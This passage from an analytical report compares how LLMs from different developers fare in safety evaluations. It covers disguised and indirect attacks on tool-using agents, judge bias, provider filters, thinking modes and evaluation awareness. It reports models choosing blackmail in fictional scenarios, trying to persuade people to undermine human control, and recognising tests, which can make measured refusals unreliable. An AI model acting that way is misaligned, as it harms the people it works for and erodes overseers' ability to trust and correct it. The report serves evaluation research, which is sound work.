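| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 33.7% (38.6%) | 20.0% (35.6%) | 78.6% (78.5%) |
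| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenClaw | 82.9% (59.6%) | 51.1% (41.7%) | 57.6% (83.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 22.6% (26.9%) | 17.6% (25.2%) | 78.6% (80.8%) |

The 70.0% is for harmful requests that Chen and colleagues had disguised as legitimate work, so it doesn't measure how often gpt-oss would carry out ordinary harmful tasks. They developed the disguises against another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, so these may work especially well on related models such as gpt-oss. When they stated the same file-management goals plainly, gpt-oss and the five other models tested carried out none of them. But on Windows tasks, gpt-oss carried out 10.8% of the plainly stated goals.

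The 70.0% is also an average that weights nine risk categories equally, although one has 54 tasks and two have four. Weighting every task equally gives 149 out of 200, or 74.5%. One of the four-task categories covers generating illegal content, such as malicious scripts, and gpt-oss had a rate of 25.0% there, or one task out of four. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model kept some sensitivity to openly malicious code, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 70%, so the data can't show that gpt-oss is safer in this category than in the others.

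The paper also concludes that gpt-oss is much less safe than every closed model tested, including GPT-5.2 in the same framework. Its results contradict this, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had higher attack success rates than gpt-oss, in this domain and overall.

gpt-oss's low overall rates are partly due to incompetence, though. It completed only 36.2% of harmless tasks across the 14 domains, and none of those in the travel domain. The file-management results are more informative about its refusals because it was reasonably capable there.

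The only other open-weight model in the test was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ran in a different framework, OpenClaw. The framework matters a lot, since moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw cut its compliance rate on direct file-management attacks from 83.6% to 33.7%. If OpenClaw also lowers DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate, the model would comply more than 82.9% of the time in OpenAI's framework. The two open models were about equally good at harmless file tasks, so gpt-oss probably has an advantage over DeepSeek-V4-Pro here. Chen and colleagues didn't test any Qwen, Kimi or Phi model.

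The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards institute NIST, also tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against four American models, including gpt-oss. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as "U.S. frontier models" to follow planted malicious instructions. That is an average for a group of models, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss performed individually.

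### Two readings of the agent results

Two things could explain why gpt-oss refuses almost all harmful requests in chat but carries out many disguised agent tasks. Its safety training may have taught it to refuse recognizably harmful requests without carrying over to agent tasks. Or agent tasks may be ambiguous enough that some compliance is legitimate. Administrators do need to copy files and change permissions, and the agent often can't check who is asking.

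If safety training didn't cover agent work, a model should refuse a request in chat but carry out the same request when it has tools. Training on safety examples with tool calls should then reduce harmful compliance without making the model refuse harmless tasks. If the model instead complies because the tasks are ambiguous, it should comply less often when the harm is clearer. People shown the disguised tasks should also disagree about which ones to refuse, and training a model to refuse more of them should make it refuse more requests from real administrators.

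The results from Rodríguez and colleagues support the training explanation, because a request can't become more ambiguous when its wording stays the same. They also found that the models' internal activity still clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present, but the signal had to be stronger before a model refused. gpt-oss-20b still refused about four-fifths of the requests, and gpt-oss-120b carried out none of the plainly stated file-management goals, so gpt-oss's safety training must apply to agent work to a considerable extent.

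In other models too, refusals learned in chat can carry over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes training models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data. Three of the models then accepted harmful requests for tool use 20, 55 and 62 percentage points less often, and still handled the harmless requests in the test. The same training gave unclear results on other models, and each result comes from a single training run.

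Some of the disguised tasks look ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to make a developer's files accessible to everyone on the machine, supposedly because the developer prefers convenience to strict security. Such requests are unwise, but people do make them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and framework did it, and the exception was gpt-oss-120b.

Ambiguity is a poor excuse for carrying out the indirect attacks, however, because the user never asked for the harmful action. It also doesn't easily explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out only 22.6% of the direct harmful file-management tasks but 78.6% of the harmless ones. Its low rate on the harmful tasks may come partly from the framework and from disguises developed against an OpenAI model. But Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a similarly low 24.2% in OpenClaw, where DeepSeek's model reached 82.9%. The requests evidently contained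 enough information for some models to refuse most of them.

When Cartagena and Teixeira used a system message to tell the models to check that an action was authorized before calling a tool, the share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 30% to 64% for Kimi K2.5. This fits both readings, because the instruction may have cleared up an ambiguity about permission, or it may have prompted refusals that the models had learned but weren't applying to tools.

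To separate the two readings, testers could pair each harmful agent task with a harmless one that needs the same tool calls, much as XSTest pairs prompts with similar wording, and state in half of the tasks who authorized the action. DTap's harmless tasks don't serve this purpose because they are mostly ordinary jobs, and a model could complete them all and still refuse an unusual request from a real administrator. Cartagena and Teixeira included 12 harmless scenarios similar to their harmful ones. Their scoring rules flagged a forbidden call in 3.8% of those runs overall, but in 14.2% of the runs with DeepSeek V3.2, which tended to request more data than the task required. Testers would therefore have to distinguish compliance with harmful requests from careless tool use.

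## Finding what else differs between the models and the tests

In Chen and colleagues' test, moving GPT-5.2 to a different agent framework cut its compliance with disguised file-management requests by more than half. Tables that compare developers often contain hidden differences like this. Rates aren't comparable if the tests differ. Even when the tests match and the rates are correct, safety training may not be what caused the gap if the models also differ in other ways.

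### Differences between the models

| Difference | How it would show | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data and filters | The model agrees to help but gives vague or wrong answers | Test its knowledge of the subject separately |
| Size | Compliance rises or falls with size within a family | Compare several sizes from each family |
| Release date | Newer models refuse published requests but not fresh ones | Write new requests |
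| Amount of reasoning training | Compliance changes between versions with the same safety training | Test versions from before and after the reasoning training |
| Distillation | The model loses refusals it had before, or takes on its teacher's | Test the teacher and the starting model too |
| Language | Compliance changes when testers translate the requests | Send the same requests in each language |

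Li and colleagues found no general relation between model size and safety across their 32 models. Larger models were less safe in the gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and R1-distilled families, but safer in Google's Gemma family. gpt-oss-120b has about eight times as many parameters as Phi-4-reasoning, but its size is unlikely to be why it refuses more.

The three safest models in that study all use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Li and colleagues don't credit the design for their safety because the families' safety data, training methods and safety efforts are "not directly comparable". They are right, but this lack of comparability also weakens their suggestion that the gaps between families reflect investment in safety.

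Release date can't explain why gpt-oss-120b did better than Kimi K3 in Reflection's test, since K3 is almost a year newer. Newer models aren't always safer in Li and colleagues' ranking either. ByteDance's Seed-OSS and Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, both from the summer of 2025, did worse than Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 2024.

The amount of reasoning training is harder to control for. Developers report it as a number of problems or training steps, but neither number measures how much the training changed the model, so there is no meaningful scale for plotting compliance against the amount of reasoning training.

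Distillation makes it unclear whose model a result describes. DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on R1's reasoning, and a table may list the result under DeepSeek, Meta or simply "R1". One of Li and colleagues' attacks succeeded on AdvBench 58.6% of the time against this model and 7.9% of the time against Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to distillation, but DeepSeek started from the newer Llama-3.3-70B, so the difference between the two Llama versions may explain some of it. DeepSeek also built some of its distilled models on chat models and others on pretrained models that had never learned to refuse, so a low average for the group doesn't show how many refusals distillation removed.

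Most comparisons use English, which may not be the main language of a developer's safety training. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) includes results for Llama-3-8B on about 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. GPT-4o judged 9 responses unsafe in English, 24 in Chinese, 52 in Italian and 129 in Swahili. A second judge, from Anthropic, found a similar pattern, with 8, 31, 56 and 133. If Moonshot or Alibaba did most of its safety work in Chinese, an English test would make its models look less safe than they are for Chinese users. Testers would have to use both languages to check for this.

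### Differences between the tests

| Difference | How it would show | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Models change places from one set of requests to another | Use several sets and report each one |
| Judge | Models change places when a second judge scores the same responses | Use two judges and have people check some responses from every model |
| System message | Rates change when only this message changes | Give every model the same message, then try others |
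| Reasoning effort | Rates change between low and high effort | Report each level separately |
| Sampling | Repeated runs of one request get different verdicts | Run every request the same number of times |
| Interface and chat format | The model continues the request instead of answering it | Use the chat format the developer specifies |
| Provider's filter | Responses come back empty or as errors | Run the weights without a filter, or count blocked requests separately |

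A large difference between models on one benchmark can disappear on another. Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests, and the Future of Life Institute retrieved these scores from it in November 2025. Higher scores indicate safer models, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
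| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

How safe R1 looks on HELM depends on which score is quoted. R1 trails GPT-5 by 0.02 on SimpleSafetyTests and by 0.51 on HarmBench. It beats Gemini on the first test but scores far lower on the second. SimpleSafetyTests is too easy to distinguish these models, since all five score above 0.9. HELM's average hides R1's weak HarmBench result because it also includes BBQ, a test of social bias on which R1 scored 0.97.

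The interface can affect measured safety as much as the benchmark does. Li and colleagues sent AdvBench's 520 requests, with no attack, to DeepSeek V3.2 through two of DeepSeek's online interfaces. Through the chat interface, 1.73% of the responses (9) were harmful, compared with 40.58% (211) through the text-completion interface. On XSTest, the rates were 0% through chat and 53.5% through text completion.

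The likely reason is that the second interface received only the bare text of the request. Chat models learn to refuse in conversations, where special markers separate the user's message from the reply. Without those markers, the model may treat the request as a document to continue. The same problem can occur with open-weight models, because each family has its own chat format and a tester running the weights has to supply the right one. A tester who uses Qwen's format for every model could blame a developer for results caused by the wrong format.

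Some other settings matter more than others. The system message strongly affected R1's refusals in RefusalBench, while reasoning effort made little difference to gpt-oss-120b in the FlagEval test.

Sampling settings can also differ between models, even in studies that otherwise treat them alike. Li and colleagues used each developer's recommended settings, such as a temperature of 0.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and 1.1 for Seed-OSS. They didn't test each model at more than one temperature, so we can't tell from their results whether temperature mattered. The number of attempts at each request certainly matters. A model that complies with a request 10% of the time will comply at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time, so a study that counts any success in ten can't be compared with one that makes a single attempt.

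### Whether another judge would give the same order

Li and colleagues had Alibaba's classifier, Qwen3Guard, judge Alibaba's own models along with everyone else's. Qwen models would benefit if they and the classifier had learned the same idea of what counts as harmful. Whether a judge's errors can change the order of models depends on whether the errors are the same for every model. Let *s* be the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and *f* the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. A model with a true compliance rate of *c* then gets a measured rate of

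$$c_{\text{measured}} = s\,c + f\,(1-c)$$

If *s* and *f* are the same for every model, and *s* is larger than *f*, the judge's errors shrink the gaps between models but don't change their order. If *s* or *f* differs between models, the errors can create a gap where none exists. Suppose two models each comply with 2% of requests, and the judge catches 95% of harmful responses from both. If it wrongly flags 3% of the first model's safe responses and 8% of the second's, the measured rates are 4.8% and 9.7%, so the second model looks about twice as unsafe even though both comply equally often.

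Li and colleagues had the classifier vote nine times, but that doesn't fix this problem. In their example of a plain refusal from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3Guard labeled the model's reasoning unsafe about 10% of the time. If the votes are independent, the chance of five or more unsafe labels out of nine is about 0.1%, so voting works well against random errors. But if the classifier wrongly labels another response unsafe 60% of the time, voting raises the chance of a wrong verdict to 73%.

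Other studies suggest that changing the judge usually preserves the broad order of models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared a keyword search with GPT-4o-mini as judges of 79 models. The two gave different absolute rates, but their rankings had a correlation of 0.87. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two judges would still disagree about which of two models is safer for about one pair in six, mostly pairs that are close together in the ranking.

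Changing the judge can also reverse, by a large margin, which of two models looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak that succeeded against Claude Haiku 24% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% of the time according to a ChatGPT judge.

There is also evidence that judges make more errors on some developers' models than on others, which a reversal would require. In *MultiBreak* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini agreed with human reviewers especially poorly on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. Two other judges differed by about 30% in the attack success rates they gave DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. Style may be part of the reason, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites research that found an apology at the start of a response changed judges' preferences by up to 98%. A model that apologizes and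 then helps may therefore score better than one that helps without apologizing.

The main result of Li and colleagues' ranking probably holds. The FlagEval team's judge gave similar results, and Qwen3Guard's errors on refusals make gpt-oss look less safe than it is.

A better design would use a judge from a company with no model in the comparison. *MUSE* (2026) rejected GPT-4o as its judge partly because GPT-4o was also one of the models under test. On the same 190 responses, GPT-4o labelled 12.1% as compliance and GPT-5.2 only 4.7%. GPT-5.2 comes from the same company, so using it instead removes only part of the conflict. Testers who save their responses can have a second judge score them later with little extra work, as *ShallowDefend* (2026) does after finding that safety judges agree only moderately.

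### What the Kimi K3 audit can and can't separate

Host, filter and thinking mode often differ together. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 for Anzen Research in two configurations that differed in all three.

| | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Moonshot | Together, another hosting company |
| Provider's filter | On | None |
| Thinking mode | On | Off |
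| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 70% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Chose blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the classifier |
| Honesty score under pressure | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Tried to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

Agarwal concludes that a single headline figure for K3 would mislead, and these results support that. The explanations are less secure. In the discussion, Agarwal attributes the changes in blackmail and honesty to the chain of thought. But the measured change is a sum:

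$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{host}} + \Delta_{\text{filter}} + \Delta_{\text{thinking}}$$

For blackmail, the total difference is at least 18 percentage points, but we can't tell from that total how much each of three possible factors contributed. The chain of thought may have made K3 behave better, Moonshot's filter may have blocked some of the bad responses, or the two hosts may have run the model differently. These factors could also interact, which would add more unknowns.

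If Agarwal had also tested K3 on Together with thinking mode on and no filter, comparing that run with configuration B would isolate the effect of thinking mode, and comparing it with configuration A would give the combined effect of host and filter.

The evidence on harmless refusals is stronger because the filter left direct traces. Moonshot's service returned empty responses to most of the harmless XSTest prompts, and Agarwal counted these as refusals. If the filter blocks a share *b* of requests and the model refuses a share *r* of the rest, the measured refusal rate is

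$$r_{\text{measured}} = b + (1-b)\,r$$

If *r* is 4%, as in configuration B, the filter must block about 69% of the prompts to produce a measured rate of 70%. That fits the report that the responses were mostly empty. This calculation assumes that thinking mode doesn't change *r*, but even with a moderate change, the filter would still account for most of the refusals.

The audit also shows how to correct for a filter after testing. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to get only 26.4% right because its provider had blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions. It got 65.1% of the others right. This correction is imperfect because a filter probably blocks the most dangerous questions, so the remaining ones aren't representative of the whole test. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish results from before and after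 they add safeguards, which would make such corrections unnecessary.

The K3 audit's figures need caution. Its list of test runs gives a range of 22% to 26% across configurations for blackmail, but the main text gives 4% for configuration A. The XSTest figures in the list and the text don't match either, and the limitations section is blank. The audit also doesn't state which configuration produced K3's StrongREJECT score of 0.048 (lower is safer). If the filter was on, the score is weak evidence of how safe the weights are.

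### Whether models recognize the test

A model may behave well because it has noticed that someone is testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and usually measure it by counting how often the chain of thought mentions a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports results from Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore that placed models in fictional scenarios where something threatened their goals or continued operation. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. An American model, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, scored highest, at nearly 80%.

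K3 recognizes such scenarios too. Agarwal read 100 of its responses, and every one explicitly stated that this was a test. In 53 of them K3 named Anthropic, which had published the original scenarios, so it had probably learned about them in training. In configuration B, K3 mentioned a test in 91% of the blackmail runs but still chose blackmail in about a quarter of them.

These rates don't carry over to plain requests. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which used ordinary preference questions, 11 of 15 models mentioned a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. Kimi K2.6 was one of the four exceptions.

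Researchers disagree about how much recognizing a test changes a model's refusals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarizes both sides. Aranguri and Bloom (Goodfire, May 2026) found that mentioning a test raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on FORTRESS, a public safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found only a limited effect in open-weight reasoning models. Some of the disagreement may come from what a model thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought a test measured its abilities than when it thought the test measured its safety.

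*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on 200 HarmBench requests, changing only the framing. Average compliance was 18.0% with the plain request, 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. Because compliance fell with both statements, the drop with the grader prompt is not clear evidence that models were behaving well for the grader. Either statement may make a model more careful, or a claim that the situation is real may sound like part of a test.

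The most detailed evidence concerns QwQ-32B. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose activity changed when QwQ wrote that it was being tested. When they held those neurons at their usual level, QwQ almost stopped mentioning tests and also refused less.

Feng and colleagues estimate that the missing mentions of a test explain only 4–10% of the overall fall in refusals, and that about half of the fall occurs because the neurons they held fixed also promote refusal directly. Even on SORRY-Bench questions where QwQ had never mentioned a test, holding 30,000 of these neurons fixed cut its refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding a similar set of random neurons fixed cut it only to 54.5%. A tester who suppresses a model's recognition of tests to measure its "real" refusal rate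 may therefore also suppress refusal itself, and so overstate how unsafe the model is.

This confound affects whether we can tell if reasoning training erodes refusals. Feng and colleagues also tested three versions of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It mentioned tests about equally often after supervised fine-tuning and after further preference training, but much more often after reasoning reinforcement learning. If recognizing tests makes a model refuse more in them, comparing refusals before and after reasoning training would understate any erosion. Recognition is also linked to model size and release date. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that models' internal ability to tell tests from real use grows with size, and *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites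 Aranguri and Bloom's finding that newer open-weight models mention tests more often.

As a rough estimate, if a model recognizes a share *a* of the requests as tests, and recognition raises its chance of refusing by *d*, its measured refusal rate is too high by *a* × *d*. If *d* were 10 percentage points, Neo's recognition rates would imply that Kimi K2.6's refusal rate is 6 points too high and DeepSeek V4 Pro's is 1.7 points too high. An error of that size could reverse a close ranking, but test recognition couldn't plausibly explain the 28-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and both R1-0528 and Qwen3 in the FlagEval test. Even if gpt-oss recognized every request as a test and the other two recognized none, its refusal rate would have to drop by 28 points in real use to close the gap.

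Testers can reduce the problem by writing requests that look like real messages. Nayan and colleagues separated a prompt's format from its purpose and found that several models that had seemed good at spotting tests then did no better than chance, so they had mostly been recognizing the format. Testers can also report compliance separately for responses that mention a test, though this misses cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't mention it.

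### A checklist for reading a cross-developer table

1. Did one team send the same requests to every model? If the rates come from different studies, don't rank the models by them.
2. Does the table give each model's exact version, size and thinking mode, and say whether it is a distilled model?
3. Did the testers run the weights themselves or use an online service, and how did they count empty or blocked responses?
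4. Did every model get its own chat format, the same system message and the same number of attempts?
5. Who made the judge, and did a second judge or human reviewers check responses from every model?
6. Is the gap larger than chance would produce with that number of requests, and does it appear on more than one benchmark?
7. Did the testers measure refusals of harmless requests under the same settings?
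8. How often did each model's chain of thought mention a test?
9. If the table comes with an explanation, do the models or configurations differ in anything besides the supposed cause?

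## Comparing thinking and non-thinking versions from one developer

Many of these differences shrink or disappear when the same developer made both versions. The pretraining text, the test conditions and the developer's priorities are then usually similar, so a gap in harmful compliance has fewer possible causes.

Researchers can compare thinking and non-thinking versions in two ways. They can turn thinking mode on and off in a single hybrid model, such as the original Qwen3. The weights stay the same, so any gap in safety comes from writing the chain of thought. They can also compare two models that a developer trained from the same base, one to reason and one to follow instructions without long reasoning. These models differ in training as well as in what they write.

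Comparing a hybrid model's thinking and non-thinking modes can't show whether reasoning training weakens refusals. Qwen3's two modes share the same weights, so they could comply with harmful requests equally often even if that training had weakened refusals in both. A hybrid model with thinking off also differs from one that never learned to reason. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B still wrote about 4,100 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 with thinking off, compared with about 11,400 with it on.

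### One model with thinking on and off

The *FlagEval Findings Report* includes four hybrid models, each tested in both modes on the same 120 harmful requests and 96 jailbreaks.

| Model | Harmful requests, thinking off | Harmful requests, thinking on | Jailbreaks, thinking off | Jailbreaks, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 12.5% | 30.0% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.3% | 32.5% | 75.0% | 33.3% |
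| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen3-235B complied with 36 plain requests with thinking on and 15 with it off, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Both modes got the same requests, so the relevant test counts only those where the modes behaved differently. In the least favourable case, the 36 and the 15 don't overlap, which leaves 51 such requests. If each were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 15 would happen about 0.5% of the time. The rise under jailbreaks is only seven prompts and could easily be due to chance.

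Gemini 2.5 Flash is the hardest model to fit to a simple rule about the effect of thinking. With thinking, its compliance with plain requests rose from 22 to 39, but the number of successful jailbreaks fell from 72 to 32, so testing only one kind of request would give the wrong idea about the other.

The FlagEval team describes the effect of thinking as mixed, except for Claude Sonnet 4, which thinking made safer in most categories. But Claude's total fell only from nine requests to seven, which is too small a change to mean much.

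### Whether to count the chain of thought

Li and colleagues also ran hybrid models in both modes, and their detailed results for four of them show how much the scoring rule matters. The table gives the share of SORRY-Bench prompts that led to unsafe text. The last column counts a response as unsafe if either the chain of thought or the final answer was unsafe.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, chain of thought | Thinking on, final answer | Thinking on, either |
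|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.79% | 9.45% | 11.48% | 15.63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.03% | 16.76% | 13.30% | 21.88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.47% | 9.94% | 9.25% | 15.43% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.92% | 7.58% | 9.12% | 12.31% |
| Average | 9.30% | 10.93% | 10.79% | 16.31% |

Thinking raises the average rate of unsafe responses from 9.3% to 16.3% if unsafe text in the chain of thought counts, but only to 10.8% if just the final answer counts. Li and colleagues highlight Qwen3-32B, where thinking multiplied the rate by 3.1. The factor is 1.9 if only final answers count.

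The two rates are related by

$$u_{\text{either}} = u_{\text{answer}} + u_{\text{chain only}}$$

where *u* is a share of responses and "chain only" means an unsafe chain of thought followed by a safe answer. For Qwen3-32B, that last term is 21.88 − 13.30, or about 8.6% of responses. With thinking off there is no chain of thought, so the term is zero whatever the model does. Scoring both parts can therefore only make thinking mode look worse. Some of the 8.6% is probably the judge's mistake too, since Qwen3Guard tends to flag chains of thought that merely discuss a harmful request.

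Someone running the weights on their own computer can read the chain of thought as easily as the answer, so a count that includes both is closer to what a misuser could get from the model. Comparing only final answers is a fairer way to test whether thinking makes a model more willing to help.

The small rise in the average is misleading because it combines opposite effects. With thinking on, the rate of unsafe final answers rose from 7.4% to 11.3% across the three Qwen3 models but fell from 14.9% to 9.1% for GLM-4.5-Air. GLM-4.5-Air was still safer with thinking on when its chain of thought was counted too.

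Li and colleagues present these as results without an added attack, but SORRY-Bench itself contains requests rewritten with 20 jailbreak methods. On both SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, the two sets with jailbreaks, they found that thinking helped both gpt-oss models, Seed-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air but hurt the Qwen3 models and Huawei's openPangu. The improvements are more convincing than the declines because the scoring rule puts thinking mode at a disadvantage, which may account for some of the harm to Qwen3 and openPangu.

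Because gpt-oss has no real setting for turning reasoning off, Li and colleagues suppressed its reasoning by altering the format of the input, which the model's training may not have prepared it for. On AdvBench, under their strongest attack, none of gpt-oss-120b's responses were unsafe when it reasoned, but 35.2% were unsafe when its reasoning was suppressed. Some of that difference may come from the altered format.

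### How consistent the Qwen3 results are

*The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports that attacks nearly always succeed more often in thinking mode. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that more reasoning raised the unsafe rate in every case they measured, but their only test with fixed weights used Qwen3. The fixed-weights test in *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) also used Qwen3, with 2,000 harmful prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection. The table compares their results with the final-answer rates from Li and colleagues. Each cell gives the rate with thinking off, then on.

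| Qwen3 size | Latif and colleagues | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1%, 52.8% | – | – |
| 1.7B | 31.7%, 40.8% | – | – |
| 4B | 16.4%, 18.9% | – | – |
| 8B | 18.3%, 20.0% | 35.4%, 41.4% | 8.8%, 11.5% |
| 14B | – | 32.3%, 35.6% | – |
| 30B-A3B | – | – | 6.5%, 9.3% |
| 32B | – | 30.9%, 41.5% | 7.0%, 13.3% |

The rate rises in all ten comparisons, although the three teams used different judges. Most of the rises are two to six percentage points. Latif and colleagues found significant differences in paired tests at the three smaller model sizes.

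When a test limits response length, a model can reach the limit while still thinking and never give an answer. Counting these blanks as refusals makes thinking mode look safer than it is. When Latif and colleagues used only prompts that got an answer in both modes, the rises were 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 points, slightly larger at three sizes and about the same at 8B.

Gao and colleagues are the exception. They found that thinking raised risk in the 0.6B and 235B models, as in the other studies, but lowered risk and led to more refusals in the mid-sized ones. Part of the disagreement may come from how they measured harm. They rated each answer from 0 to 3, and the average rating can fall while the share of unsafe answers rises, if thinking replaces a few very harmful answers with a larger number of mildly harmful ones. That wouldn't explain the extra refusals, though they detected those by searching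 for set phrases, which is unreliable. Their requests also differ from the jailbreak-heavy sets in two of the other studies. On balance, thinking probably makes the original Qwen3 models somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests, though this is less certain for the mid-sized ones. The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5-Air show that this doesn't hold for hybrid models in general.

### Two models trained from the same base

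Developers have increasingly released separate instruct and reasoning versions instead of a single model with a switch for thinking. The *FlagEval Findings Report* covers two such pairs from Alibaba, as well as DeepSeek's chat model V3-0324 and reasoning model R1-0528, which share a pretrained base.

| Pair | Harmful requests, instruct or chat | Harmful requests, reasoning | Jailbreaks, instruct or chat | Jailbreaks, reasoning |
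|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 10.0% | 9.2% | 12.5% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10.0% | 5.8% | 28.1% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 and R1-0528 | 30.8% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 39.6% |

On plain requests, no pair shows a difference larger than chance could produce. R1-0528 complied 30.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for gpt-oss-120b, but the chat model from the same base as R1-0528 complied just as often, so R1's reasoning training isn't needed to explain its rate. Under jailbreaks, the reasoning version did much better in the Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek pairs.

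The 9.2% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-2507 is less reliable than the other figures. GPT-4.1 mini, the team's second judge, flagged 29.7% of that model's answers and only 16.8% of those from the original Qwen3-235B in thinking mode. The main scores rank the two models in the opposite order. Either the judges disagree sharply about these models or someone swapped two rows.

Li and colleagues reached a different result for Qwen3-Next. They found that the reasoning versions of both Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30B-A3B were more vulnerable than the instruct versions without an added attack, but less vulnerable under the strongest attacks. They counted the chain of thought, which could explain why they disagree with FlagEval about results without an added attack.

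In the Ministral 3 family, from the French company Mistral, the 14-billion-parameter instruct model was safer than its reasoning counterpart under every condition. Li and colleagues did not see this in any of the other twelve families. The two models were trained differently from the pretrained model onward, so reasoning may not be the cause. According to *Ministral 3*, the reasoning version went through supervised fine-tuning on short and long chains of thought, then reinforcement learning, then preference training. Mistral filtered the reasoning examples for bad formatting, repetition and unwanted changes of language, but doesn't mention a safety filter. The instruct model may be safer because its training included more or better refusals.

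OLMo 3 allows a closer comparison because the Allen Institute for AI released versions from each stage of training. Latif and colleagues measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Instruct and Think models, which share a base model, gave unsafe final answers on two safety benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

| Stage | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | SORRY-Bench, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | AILuminate, Think |
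|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

The finished Think model is less safe than the finished Instruct model on both benchmarks, by more than chance would explain. The gap was already there after supervised fine-tuning, so the reinforcement learning that followed can't have created it. The gap was wider at that earlier stage, at 5.9 points on SORRY-Bench compared with 3.7 in the finished models. The two main possible causes are learning to imitate long reasoning and the other differences in the fine-tuning data. Latif and colleagues warn that they can't separate these, because the two branches used different data and objectives.

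Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning are a better-matched pair in their safety training. Abdin and colleagues built on Phi-4's safety training for the reasoning model and took some of its safety prompts from those used for Phi-4. Phi-4-reasoning still did slightly worse than Phi-4 in Microsoft's safety test.

Some of that decline may come from the judge. Abdin and colleagues caution that judge models aren't yet good at reading long chains of thought, in which a model may restate the problem or explore hypothetical versions of it, and that this can cause false alarms. They don't say whether the judge in their safety test read the chain of thought or only the answer. The outside tests by Cisco and the FlagEval team don't show whether safety really declined, because Cisco tested only Phi-4 and the FlagEval team tested only Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

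### Why thinking might help one model and hurt another

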